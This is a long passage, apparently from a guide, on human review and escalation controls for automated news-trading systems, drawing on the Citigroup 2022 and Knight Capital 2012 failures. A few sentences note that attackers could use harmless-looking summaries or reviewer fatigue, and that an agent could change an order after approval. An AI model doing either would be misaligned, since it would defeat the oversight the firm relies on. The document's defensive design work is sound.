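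Professional traders may also be more careful than online workers who earn £1.95 for the whole task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't had tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine had also tested experts on realistic tasks, and their evidence of automation bias was much weaker. The effect of time pressure is also unsettled, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology. But expertise doesn't guarantee attention, as a trader at Citigroup showed in 2022.

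### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

The trader worked on a London desk that hedges the bank's client trades, and wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. That created an order to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

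This case is an unusually detailed record of how people respond to trading alerts, although news played no part in the mistake. Much of the detail comes from the FCA, and some from the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks.

| London time | What appeared on a screen | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| About 8:54 | A value field that read −58,000,000 because a price feed was down | The trader saw the expected number and went on |
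| 8:56 | A pop-up with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling | The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once |
| Moments later | A final confirmation box with a total of about $196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" |
| From 8:56:40 | 284 alerts about orders above $25 million each | The team on duty didn't escalate them |
| 9:07 | A short position of $800 million, growing fast, where the trader expected a long one of $1.075 billion | The trader found the mistake and cancelled the order at 9:10:30 |
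| 9:31 | An email from a second monitoring team | Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later |

Of the 711 warnings, 65 were hard blocks, which stopped $248 billion of the basket. The trader could override the rest without reading or scrolling through them. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list, and it stated only that the system couldn't find the value because it lacked market data.

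Other controls stopped or suspended much of what remained, and the software sold in small slices. By the time the trader cancelled the order, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The bank lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling.

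### What the case suggests for screen design

Reviewers can miss an important warning in a long list. They should see the largest problem first, with the total for the whole trade above any details. In 2018, a Citigroup monitoring team didn't notice an alert about a rejected sell order until the closing auction was over. The bank had bought 2 million shares without making the matching sale, and lost $2.7 million. Its monitoring screen didn't rank alerts by size, and an internal review concluded that it should.

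A missing value should stop the trade, as it does on the preparation sheet for statistics. In 2022 the software replaced a missing price with −1, which happened to produce a number that looked right, and it gave only another soft warning about the unknown total.

The confirmation box is the strongest evidence in this case that a better screen may not solve the problem. The box was short and showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader still clicked "OK". A comparison might have helped, such as "3,400 times the size you intended", but the system could calculate that only if it had the intended value. One solution is to have the trader type the intended value a second time, without seeing the first entry, and to block the order if the two differ.

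Reviewers should do that extra work when they approve an order. Results from Beck and colleagues suggest that people reject less when rejecting takes more effort, so a reviewer should be able to stop an order with one click and give the reason afterwards.

An on-screen alert does not replace a hard block. The bank's New York desk had blocked baskets above a set total value since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. According to the FCA, the same block in London would have prevented the incident.

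The monitoring teams failed for different reasons. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and its replacements were answering clients' questions about the falling market and searching news services for the cause while a monitoring screen showed alerts about their own bank's orders. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. A firm that filters its alerts therefore has to check what the filter removes, and anyone covering for an absent reviewer needs time set aside for the job.

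### The review screen

The next table lists the contents of a review screen, using a proposed trade in Norvane shares.

| Field | Norvane example | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed trade and size | Norvane Pumps, 4,000 shares, €80,000; 0.4% of a normal day's trading | Wrong company, extra zeros |
| Source and first publication time | Company release through a newswire, 7:00:00 today; no earlier copy found | Forgery, old news |
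| Exact passage | "raises 2026 profit forecast to €48 million", with a link to the full release | Misreading |
| Contrary evidence | Consensus €54 million | Missing context |
| History | Previous forecast €45 million, published in February | Repeated or withdrawn figures |
| Time left | 1 minute 40 seconds | A decision that comes too late |
| If nobody answers | The order stays on hold and expires at 7:30 | Release by default |

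*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends that AI agents in general pause by default when the user doesn't respond. It also recommends buttons for approving, rejecting and modifying an action. Someone reviewing news-based trades needs the modify button to reduce an order. The guide's coloured signal for how easily the user can undo an action is less useful here, because every executed trade would be red. It would be more useful to show the reviewer the most the firm could lose if the story is false.

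Separate software should copy the passage from the original item, because a summary by the trading model could repeat the model's misreading. A summary could also be part of an attack. The Singapore Consensus describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks using harmless-looking summaries or so many requests that reviewers tire. A separate search should supply the contrary evidence for the same reasons. If it finds nothing, the screen should list the sources searched.

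An approval must apply only to the order on the screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the software carries out. If an agent changes the size or the security after approval, the order should go back on hold.

### What to hide until the reviewer has a view

The screen should at first hide the system's buy or sell recommendation, its confidence and its stated reasons. The reviewer reads the passage and the evidence, then records a view of good news, bad news or no trade. The screen then shows the hidden information.

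In the Norvane example, a reviewer who sees a forecast of €48 million beside a consensus of €54 million would probably record "bad news". The screen then shows the system's buy order, and the disagreement keeps the order on hold. A reviewer who had seen "buy, 96% confidence" first might have taken the word "raises" as confirmation.

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is much easier than working it out alone. A link to the relevant sentence in the source makes checking easier, but a fluent paragraph about why the shares should rise mostly makes the proposed trade sound better.

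The screen should also initially hide colleagues' decisions and the price move since the story appeared. A price move can seem to confirm a false report, as it did with United Airlines. The reviewer still needs to see the price before releasing the order.

Recording a view first takes a few seconds, which is acceptable in a two-minute review but probably not in a twenty-second veto. It also lets the firm measure automation bias directly. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a method that counts how often people abandon a correct first judgment after seeing wrong advice. A firm that records both the first view and the final decision can calculate this for each reviewer, though collecting enough faulty items may take months.

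### Do people improve a machine's decisions?

The best-known financial study of the question is encouraging. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained an AI model to predict share prices twelve months ahead and compared its predictions with those of professional stock analysts. The model used company reports, industry data and economic indicators, but not the analysts' forecasts. It beat the analysts in 54.5% of predictions between 2001 and 2018 according to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), or 55.9% according to a summary for the research institute Inquire Europe.

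The model did best when information was plentiful and easy to obtain. The analysts did better on companies in financial distress or with many intangible assets, such as patents and brands, where knowledge of the institution matters. Combining the two improved on the model alone and substantially reduced extreme errors.

The reduction in extreme errors is the most attractive result for a trading desk, since preventing rare disasters is the main reason to have a reviewer. It also suggests which alerts deserve an experienced person's time. A report that a struggling company may default needs more judgment than a routine profit figure. But the analysts made their forecasts without seeing the model's, and they had far more than two minutes. The study therefore shows the value of an independent human opinion, which a reviewer who approves the machine's proposal may not provide.

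A broader and less encouraging 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a combination can beat the average person and still do worse than the best machine. For news trading, this suggests asking people to check a source or notice missing context, and leaving software to calculate how far a statistic differs from the forecast.

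In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues let students in a laboratory market trade by hand, use simple trading robots, or do both. In the 13 sessions with robots, price bubbles were no smaller than in the four without, and sudden crashes and surges were more frequent in the early rounds. Students who used robots didn't earn more on average, but those who also traded by hand did. Because students chose how to trade, those who did both may have been better traders to begin with.

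### When a reviewer makes a bad system look safe

Ben Green makes a deeper objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people generally can't provide the oversight such policies expect, and that the policies legitimise faulty algorithms because a person appears to be in charge. He wrote about governments, but a trading firm could also use human review to legitimise a faulty system. If one reviewer clears 54 alerts in an hour, the firm still has a named approver for every trade and can point to that person when something goes wrong.

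The law can require more than a person's presence. The EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. But awareness is a weak remedy, since the Citigroup trader presumably already knew why warnings matter.

The regulators' response to that case is a stronger reply. They fined the bank even though a person had clicked through the pop-up, and they criticised its missing hard block, poorly designed pop-up and understaffed monitoring. But they imposed the fines two years after the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake.

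Green would require an institution to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it. Trading firms are better placed to do that than many public bodies, because they learn fairly soon whether a story was true. In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA found that some of the ten trading firms it examined already took random samples of closed market-abuse alerts for a second review. At others, a few employees were responsible for a large volume of alerts.

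A firm can include test items with known faults among the alerts and share the results internally. If reviewers catch only a third of the faults, the firm should set its order sizes and hard blocks as if no one were reviewing the alerts.

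## Escalation, stopping and restarting

A firm writes an escalation rule in advance so that a reviewer who can't settle a doubt about an order knows whom to call and what happens to the order in the meantime. The rule defines a trigger, such as a takeover story that only one source carries. It names the first person to contact and a deputy, and sets a time limit for their answer. It also sets out what they may do on their own authority, what the software does if nobody answers, and the requirement to record the time, evidence, decision and reason.

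At Citigroup in May 2022, the desk that received the alerts didn't escalate them, and nobody answered the second monitoring team's email. According to the FCA, the desk didn't know that the bank's own order was involved in the market's fall until a senior manager told them. Email is a poor way to escalate anything urgent, because the sender can't tell whether anyone has read it. A phone call or a message that the recipient must acknowledge is better, but the firm still has to plan for what happens if nobody responds.

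### What happens if nobody answers

If nobody answers, the order should usually stay on hold. In the earlier $2 million example, a true signal gained 0.4%, or $8,000, and a false one lost 8%, or $160,000. About 8% of the alerts in the previous section identified real faults. If the software released every unanswered order from such a group, it would lose an average of

0.08 × $160,000 − 0.92 × $8,000 = $5,440

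per order. Holding them all costs nothing except the missed profits, which this average already includes.

The same reasoning applies to halting a whole system, but a halt is easier to abuse. A forger who knows the rule could send a series of false stories to keep the firm out of the market. The firm can limit the damage by suspending the source of the stories first and stopping the whole system only if losses or orders are out of control.

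A careless restart can leave a firm with half of a trade, just as a sudden halt can (see the section on automatic limits). Citigroup's 2018 loss began when an exchange rejected both a large purchase and the matching sale because each exceeded its size limit. Trying to help, the monitoring desk split the purchase into two smaller orders and resent the first. This created the exposure, because the desk didn't know about the sale and restarted only half of the trade. The PRA found that the monitoring system didn't link the purchase and the sale and that the trader hadn't mentioned them to the desk.

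An alert should therefore show any linked orders and the position that a stop would leave. The default is to hold an order that opens a position. An order that completes a hedge or closes a position can continue by default, within tight limits on size and speed, while someone with more authority decides.

### A ladder of four levels

The next table sets out an escalation ladder for a small trading desk. The amounts are examples, and a firm should base its own on the losses it can absorb.

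| Level | Trigger | Time to answer | Authority | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Unconfirmed source | 2 minutes | Reject, reduce or release orders up to €500,000 | The order stays on hold |
| Desk head | Held order above €500,000, or sources that contradict each other | 2 minutes | Decide on larger orders; suspend a share or a news source | The order expires, and the software blocks new purchases of that share |
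| Risk officer | Three stories that fail the same check within 30 minutes, a loss above €25,000, or twice the normal order rate | 1 minute | Stop the whole system and cancel its orders | The software suspends the source, or stops the system if the trigger was a loss or the order rate |
| Senior manager | Loss above €75,000, or a stop that leaves a large unhedged position | 5 minutes | Decide what to do with positions; stop other systems | The system stays stopped, and the risk officer may hedge up to an agreed amount |

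Alerts can skip levels. A loss above €25,000 goes straight to the risk officer, because waiting for a reviewer and then a desk head would add four minutes while the loss grows. The time allowed is also shorter for a running loss than for an order on hold, which can't lose money while it waits.

No level can release an order above a hard block. The desk head decides only on orders below it.

### A false takeover, minute by minute

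In this invented example, Norvane Pumps trades at €20 when a newswire carries a forged press release saying that Halden Group will buy it for €28 a share. The trading firm lets its system send a fifth of each order immediately and holds the rest for review.

| Time | Event and decision | Position, at cost | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The system buys 8,000 Norvane shares at an average of €24 and puts an order for another 32,000 on hold. The price reaches €25. | €192,000 | +€8,000 |
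| 10:02 | The reviewer finds nothing on either company's website. At €26 the held order is worth €832,000, so it goes to the desk head. | €192,000 | +€16,000 |
| 10:03 | Halden denies the offer. The desk head rejects the order and suspends purchases of Norvane. The price falls to €23. | €192,000 | −€8,000 |
| 10:05 | The same newswire carries takeover releases about two other companies, and the system buys €200,000 of each. Norvane is at €22. | €592,000 | −€16,000 |
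| 10:06 | Neither company's website has the release. That makes three stories with the same failure, so the risk officer gets an alert. Norvane is at €21.50. | €592,000 | −€20,000 |
| 10:07 | The risk officer hasn't answered. The software suspends the newswire and calls the deputy. Norvane is at €21, and the other shares are down 5%. | €592,000 | −€44,000 |
| 10:08 | A fourth false release arrives, and the system sends no order. The deputy stops the whole system. Norvane is at €20.50, and the others are down 12.5%. | €592,000 | −€78,000 |
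| 10:10 | The senior manager decides to sell all three positions in small orders. | €592,000 | About −€80,000 |
| 10:30 | The desk has sold Norvane at an average of €20.25 and the others at 15% below cost. | None | −€90,000 |

The position showed a profit for the first two minutes because other traders also believed the story, so a loss limit would not have stopped the system from buying the other 32,000 shares. If it had bought them at €25.50 and sold them at €20.25, the firm would have lost another €168,000. The hold prevented that loss because its trigger was the unconfirmed source.

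The desk head should have suspended the newswire as well as Norvane. By 10:03 there was good reason to think that someone had sent a forgery through the newswire, and the ladder allowed the desk head to suspend it. This would have prevented the purchases of the other two companies and saved €60,000, two thirds of the loss. A firm could automatically suspend a channel when the company named in a release it carried denies the release.

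### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million after its software traded out of control for 45 minutes. This is the best-documented case of a firm with no rule for stopping, although news played no part in the failure. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

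Knight's order router, which split parent orders into child orders, still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on August 1. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the internal signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still had the old code and would start Power Peg when it received the signal.

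The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when pre-market orders passed through the router. By 9:30 Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending child orders for each well after it had been filled. The router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

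When the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed that limit within the first second. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or send alerts, and it lagged during heavy trading. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new positions came from.

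The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then started Power Peg as well.

| Stage | What went wrong | Rule that was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, from July 27 | A technician missed one server | A second person checks every server |
| 8:01 to 9:30 | Staff ignored 97 error emails | A named person must explain any router error before the open, or the router stays off |
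| From 9:30 | Positions passed the account's limit | The software blocks new orders at the limit |
| During the search for the cause | The router stayed connected to the market | Staff disconnect a system first and diagnose it afterwards |
| Attempted fix | Staff changed seven working servers during live trading | Nobody changes a live system without a test and an approval |

The SEC concluded that either a simple double-check of the installation or proper monitoring of the emails could have averted the whole event. Monitoring the emails was less certain to work. Knight had almost an hour and a half to act on them, but they referred to a function the firm had abandoned nine years earlier, so a reader might have dismissed them as harmless. The rule in the table therefore keeps the router off until someone can explain the error.

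Once trading had begun, a rule on when to disconnect mattered most, because staff could have followed it without understanding the fault. If the loss grew evenly, disconnecting the router at 9:35 would have limited it to about $50 million. Disconnecting would also have interrupted service to customers, which may be one reason staff hesitated, although the SEC doesn't say so. It did find that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

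Knight's trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the American market access rule, according to the SEC (2013).

### Who must watch the system in real time

Article 16 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time whenever it is sending orders. The trader in charge of the algorithm must do this, and so must the risk management function or a separate risk control function. The risk control staff can work for an outside company, but they must not report to the trader and must have the power to challenge the trader's decisions.

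ESMA doesn't consider the head of a trading desk independent of the desk's traders, and it doesn't think an IT department has enough power to challenge a trader. The risk officer in the four-level ladder must therefore see the alerts directly, not just those the desk head passes on. A firm that left a problem mainly to its technology team, as Knight did, would not meet this standard.

Under RTS 6, the monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of the event. It must also raise an alert when one of the firm's algorithms triggers a trading venue's circuit breaker. Staff must respond "in a timely manner" and take remedial action as soon as possible, but RTS 6 gives them no fixed deadline. The firm has to set its own time limit, and a supervisor can ask how it did so.

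These alerts are meant to detect unexpected or disorderly trading, not normal-sized orders based on false stories. The firm therefore has to add its own triggers for problems with the news.

Regulators, trading venues and clearing firms must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times. RTS 6 requires firms to test their contact procedures periodically, including those for outside trading hours. Firms should also run a separate test for public holidays, because the Citigroup error occurred on a British bank holiday, when the normal monitoring team was on leave but many European exchanges were open.

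The person who answers also needs a choice of responses. ESMA lists several, from stopping one algorithm in one security to withdrawing from the market or using the kill switch. It expects firms to write down in advance what they will do in situations such as a trader repeatedly triggering the same block.

### After the stop

After a stop, several jobs have to start at the same time, and one must be finished within 30 minutes, so the firm should assign them to different people beforehand.

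The firm should first confirm with the venue or the broker that each order has been cancelled. At Citigroup, the trader needed several attempts to cancel the mistaken basket, and succeeded about three and a half minutes after the wrong position was first noticed. At that morning's average pace, the bank would have sold about $350 million of shares in that time.

The next decision is what to do with the positions. If the stop interrupted a hedge, the simplest solution is often to complete the hedge. If the position rests on a false story, a market hedge doesn't help much. Selling index futures against the Norvane shares would have protected the firm from a fall in the whole market, but not from the loss of the takeover premium. Selling the 8,000 shares gradually was reasonable because they were less than 1% of a normal day's trading in Norvane. Knight had over $6 billion of unwanted positions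 and could not exit them as easily.

If the firm learns that a story is false before the public does, for example through a private call to the company, any sale should require a compliance officer's approval, because the firm may be trading on inside information.

A third person contacts the exchange about mistaken trades. Nasdaq's *Clearly Erroneous Filing* requires a firm to submit a form within 30 minutes of the trade, with the time, security, number of shares, price and side, and a factual reason for believing the trade was clearly erroneous. Nasdaq generally decides within 30 minutes of receiving the form. For trades at extreme prices outside regular hours, it may accept a request up to an hour after the trade.

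This procedure will probably not help a firm that bought on a false story, because it covers trades at wrong prices and most trades made on false stories take place at the market price. Nasdaq also narrowed the procedure in 2022, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2022). During regular hours, trades within the Limit Up-Limit Down price bands now stand, with few exceptions, such as trades made after the main exchange has halted the share. Nasdaq argues that the bands already prevent the worst prices and that traders need to know their trades are final.

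Nasdaq has more scope to cancel trades before the open and after the close, when the bands don't apply. For a share priced at up to $25, it cancels a trade if the price is at least 20% away from a reference price, usually that of the previous trade. Suppose a false story lifts a share from $20 to $23.50 before the open, and the firm then buys at $24. That is only 2% above the last trade, so by that measure the purchase stands. But Nasdaq may choose another reference price when news has moved a share. If it chose $20, the purchase would be exactly 20% higher and would qualify. It is therefore worth asking Nasdaq to cancel the trade, but the firm should manage the position as if Nasdaq will refuse.

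The compliance officer decides whom else to tell. RTS 6 requires a firm to inform its regulator promptly of any material breach of its electronic security, and to report suspected market manipulation. The firm would need to report an intruder in its own news feed as a security breach, and may need to report a forged release from an outside newswire as suspected manipulation. Clients need to know which of their orders the firm cancelled, which are still active and when they will hear more. The firm should tell them only what it has confirmed.

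The firm copies the evidence before anyone repairs the software, because a repair can overwrite the system state that caused the error and make the error impossible to reproduce. The evidence includes the records the firm keeps for every trade, the model and software versions, the alerts, and the messages between staff. The firm also compares its own trading records with those of its brokers and venues.

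### Conditions for restarting

The desk loses money while its system is off, so its staff have a reason to restart it too early. RTS 6 recognises that a firm needs to resume trading in good time, but the firm should apply four conditions to every restart.

The first condition for restarting is that the firm has found the cause. For the false takeover, the firm needs to know why its controls let three purchases through, as well as that the release was forged. In October 2011, one of Knight's desks mistakenly used test data to generate prices for real trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system, but the SEC found that it didn't consider whether its controls would stop mistaken orders from other systems. If the firm can't find the cause, it can run the system without letting it send orders and compare its proposals with what a person would have done.

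The repaired system must also pass a test outside the live market. In the Norvane case, the firm would replay the four forged releases, then a set of genuine takeover announcements to check that the repair doesn't block all takeover news. If an LLM reads the news, the firm should run each item several times because the LLM's answers can vary. The test must also cover the stop procedure, from the alert to the cancelled order.

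Someone outside the trading desk approves the restart. The European Commission requires a person designated by senior management to authorise any substantial update to a trading algorithm, and the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. The approver should see the test results, the open positions and a list of the questions that remain unanswered. If a newswire carried a forged story and can't explain how it got in, for example, the approver can let the system restart without that source.

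Finally, the system restarts with small orders. The FCA found that firms introducing new algorithms sent small pilot trades and examined them closely, and firms can restart a system the same way. On the first day, the Norvane system might send first orders of €40,000 instead of €200,000, with a reviewer approving each one. For the rest of the week, it might send first orders of €100,000. The approver sets these lower limits as hard blocks before trading resumes. If the same check fails again, the system is switched off and the firm repeats the whole process.

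## Testing, periodic review and accountability

A firm launching a news-trading system for the first time knows less about it than a firm restarting a repaired one, so it has more to test. After launch, it has to keep measuring the performance of both the software and the reviewers, because either can get worse without anyone noticing.

### Tests before launch

According to ESMA's summary, the EU's RTS 6 requires firms to carry out conformance testing, stress testing and scenario analysis. Conformance testing checks that an algorithm works properly with the trading venue's systems. These tests can reveal software that sends malformed or excessive orders, but not software that interprets news incorrectly. The tests below are meant to detect those errors of interpretation.

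| Test | Norvane example | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past news | Two years of company announcements, each at the moment it reached the firm | It uses only information available at that moment |
| False and stale items | A forged resignation; the 2023 profit warning without its date | It rejects the item or holds the order |
| Missing fields | The €48 million forecast without a consensus | It sends no order |
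| Simultaneous events | Twenty companies publish results at 7:00 | The total position stays within its limit, and late signals expire |
| Running without orders | Several weeks of live news, with no connection to the broker | Its error rate is below the level the firm set beforehand |
| Small live trades | Orders of €2,000 instead of €80,000 | The firm's records match the broker's |

A replay must include the time each item reached the firm, the time of any correction, and the consensus forecast at that point. Wrong times can make a losing strategy look profitable, as Wang's benchmark showed. Ordinary months contain few forgeries, so the firm should add days like the one when the mistaken Nordea flash appeared. The FCA found that some trading firms deliberately chose stressful periods for their simulations and quickly added new ones as they occurred. But a replay can't show how the firm's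 own orders would have moved the price.

Testing simultaneous events is particularly important for slow systems. Suppose an LLM takes ten seconds per headline and reads four at once. If 60 headlines arrive at 7:00, it finishes the last one 150 seconds later, using prices that may be that old. ESMA says that systems should withstand twice the volume of messages or trades of the previous six months. A firm could apply the same standard to headlines and test with 120, which would take the LLM five minutes.

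Running the system without placing orders takes longer, but it uses events whose outcome nobody knows yet. In the earlier $2 million example, the firm needed 93 checked signals with no false ones to be confident that fewer than 3.2% were false. At six signals a day, that takes 16 trading days. The last stage of testing is small live trades. Many of the firms in the FCA's review gave an established algorithm the same scrutiny as a new one when they moved it to another market.

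### Why an LLM may know how the story ended

An LLM learns from text collected up to a certain date, its training cutoff. If the firm tests the model by replaying news from before that date, the training data may include later articles that describe what happened next. This error, called look-ahead bias, makes the model seem better at prediction than it is.

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave a model earnings calls from late 2019 and asked it to predict risks for the following year. Some answers mentioned the pandemic, which nobody on those calls could have foreseen. In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that LLMs could recall exact past values of economic statistics. Telling the models to ignore anything after a given date didn't solve the problem, and removing names was also unreliable.

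The effect on a trading test may still be small. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) compared trades based on original headlines with trades based on the same headlines without company names. Within the model's training period, trades based on the anonymous headlines did better. Glasserman and Lin attribute this to the model's general associations with a company, which interfered with its reading of the headline and hurt results more than its memory helped them.

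*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), by He, Lv and colleagues, describes models trained only on text available at each point in time. In a test on financial news, trading on these models' output produced about the same risk-adjusted return as using a much larger ordinary model, which suggests that look-ahead bias was modest in that test. However, few trading firms will train their own models, and the result may not hold for other models or strategies.

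The most practical protection is to test the model on news from after its training cutoff and compare the results with those for older news. Suppose a model predicts the direction correctly for 60% of older items and 53% of newer ones. With 400 items in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. A change in the market could also explain the gap, but the firm should plan with 53% either way. The firm must also switch off web search when it replays past news, or the agent can look up the outcome.

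### Testing the reviewers

A firm can test its reviewers by mixing items with known faults into a simulated queue of alerts, which appears on the normal review screen but has no connection to the market. Reviewers know that such tests take place, but not which items are faulty. The firm should never put faulty items into a feed that a live system reads.

If a reviewer misses a share m of faults, the chance of catching all n seeded faults is (1 − m)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the firm needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which means the reviewer must catch 299 seeded faults without a miss.

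| Miss rate the firm wants to claim | Seeded items needed with no misses | Seeded items needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 14 | 22 |
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |

The proportion of faulty alerts in the test should be about the same as in the real queue, since people look harder when faults are common. If one alert in twelve is faulty, a test with 299 faults needs 3,588 alerts, which take about 120 hours to review at two minutes each. The firm can split the work among four reviewers, but the result then measures only their average performance. The result also applies only to the mix of faults in the test. Reviewers who catch every alert that identifies the wrong company may still miss most misleading headlines.

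A miss rate below 1% is probably out of reach for people. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants missed 18% of misspelt numbers, the easiest kind of error. The 299-item test is better suited to automatic checks, such as a duplicate detector, which can process that many items in minutes.

It is more useful to test whether reviewers catch enough faults to justify the delay. In the $2 million example, they must catch at least about 53% of faults. A reviewer who catches 80 of 100 seeded faults clearly passes, because their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%.

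### What to measure every quarter

The regular review has to cover orders that reviewers rejected and orders nobody reviewed, as well as approved trades. About a week after each decision, someone outside the desk checks whether the story was true, new and correctly read. These are invented results for one quarter, with an average order of $500,000.

| Decision | Sound | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer released the order | 325 | 5 |
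| Reviewer rejected the order | 50 | 20 |
| Order ran without review (sample of 150 from 600) | 147 | 3 |

If the firm looked only at released orders, it would find five faults in 330 and conclude that all was well, without seeing that reviewers had rejected 50 good trades.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 5 / (5 + 20) | 20% |
| False alarm rate: sound orders that reviewers rejected | 50 / (50 + 325) | 13% |
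| Time to decision | Median; slowest tenth | 70 seconds; over 115 seconds |
| Overrides: orders released despite a warning | 3 faulty out of 40, against 2 out of the other 290 | 7.5% against 0.7% |
| Profit lost by waiting | 325 × $500,000 × (0.40% − 0.25%) | $243,750 |
| Profit lost through wrong rejections | 50 × $500,000 × 0.40% | $100,000 |
| Losses prevented | 20 × $500,000 × 8% | $800,000 |

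After paying $20 for each of the 400 reviews, the firm is $448,250 better off than if it had let all the held orders go through. The losses prevented are the least certain figure, because the firm has to estimate what each rejected order would have lost. The estimate should use the exit that the system had planned, so that no one can choose a convenient price afterwards.

With only 25 faults in the quarter, the true miss rate could be from about 7% to 41%. Narrowing that range requires seeded tests. Very short decision times are also worth checking, since a reviewer who releases orders after five seconds can't have opened the source.

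### How the results change the tiers

The firm uses the measured values to recalculate the break-even point, the share of false signals above which review is worthwhile. Reviewers rejected more than the assumed 5% of sound orders, but 62.5% of the gain remained after the delay instead of 50%. The break-even point therefore falls from 3.2% to about 2.8%. About 6% of the held orders were faulty, so that group stays in the review tier.

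The orders that ran without review are harder to judge. Three faults in a sample of 150 is 2%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%. The firm can't yet say whether these trades belong in the automatic tier, so it should keep them at reduced size and check more of them. If it checked all 600 and found the same 2%, the range would still be about 1.0% to 3.5%. After a second quarter with the same result, the upper end would be about 3.0%, which is still slightly too high for the automatic tier.

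Because reviewers overrode warnings, the firm could require a second person's approval to release an order despite a warning. If the missed faults had suspicion scores just under the filter's threshold, the firm can also lower the threshold, provided the reviewers have time for the extra alerts.

A group of trades should move to a stricter tier immediately after a serious miss, and to a looser one only when the evidence supports it and someone outside the trading desk agrees. ESMA expects firms to count how often each automatic limit triggers. A limit that never triggers may be too loose, and one that triggers daily may lead traders to ignore it.

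### When a change requires new tests

Test results apply to the system as it was on the day of the test. Firms must test again after any material change, which ESMA considers to be one that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance with the rules. ESMA also gives a non-exhaustive list of changes that should make a firm consider retesting. The examples on the right apply that list to news trading.

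| Type of change on ESMA's list | News-trading example |
|---|---|
| Logic or decision rules | A new prompt, or a lower tone score for buying |
| Execution behaviour | Ten child orders instead of twenty |
| Scope | The first trades in smaller companies or on another exchange |
| Risk controls | A higher position limit, or a different alert trigger |
| External dependencies | A replacement news feed or a new LLM vendor |
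| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining the scoring model on last year's news |

A replacement feed can cause trouble even if it carries the same stories. If the old feed gave the time of first publication and the new one gives the time of the latest update, the system will treat old stories as new.

ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm adjusts its scoring model every month, and each adjustment changes 1% of its decisions. After ten months, up to 10% of decisions may differ from those of the version the firm tested. The firm should compare every new version with both last month's version and the last fully tested one, using a fixed set of news items. It might require a full retest once 3% of decisions differ from those of the fully tested version. The same comparison can reveal unannounced changes to an outside vendor's model.

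The automatic limits need their own tests, which ESMA expects before first use, after any major change to the software that runs the limits, and after an incident or market change that casts doubt on them.

### What the FCA found at ten firms

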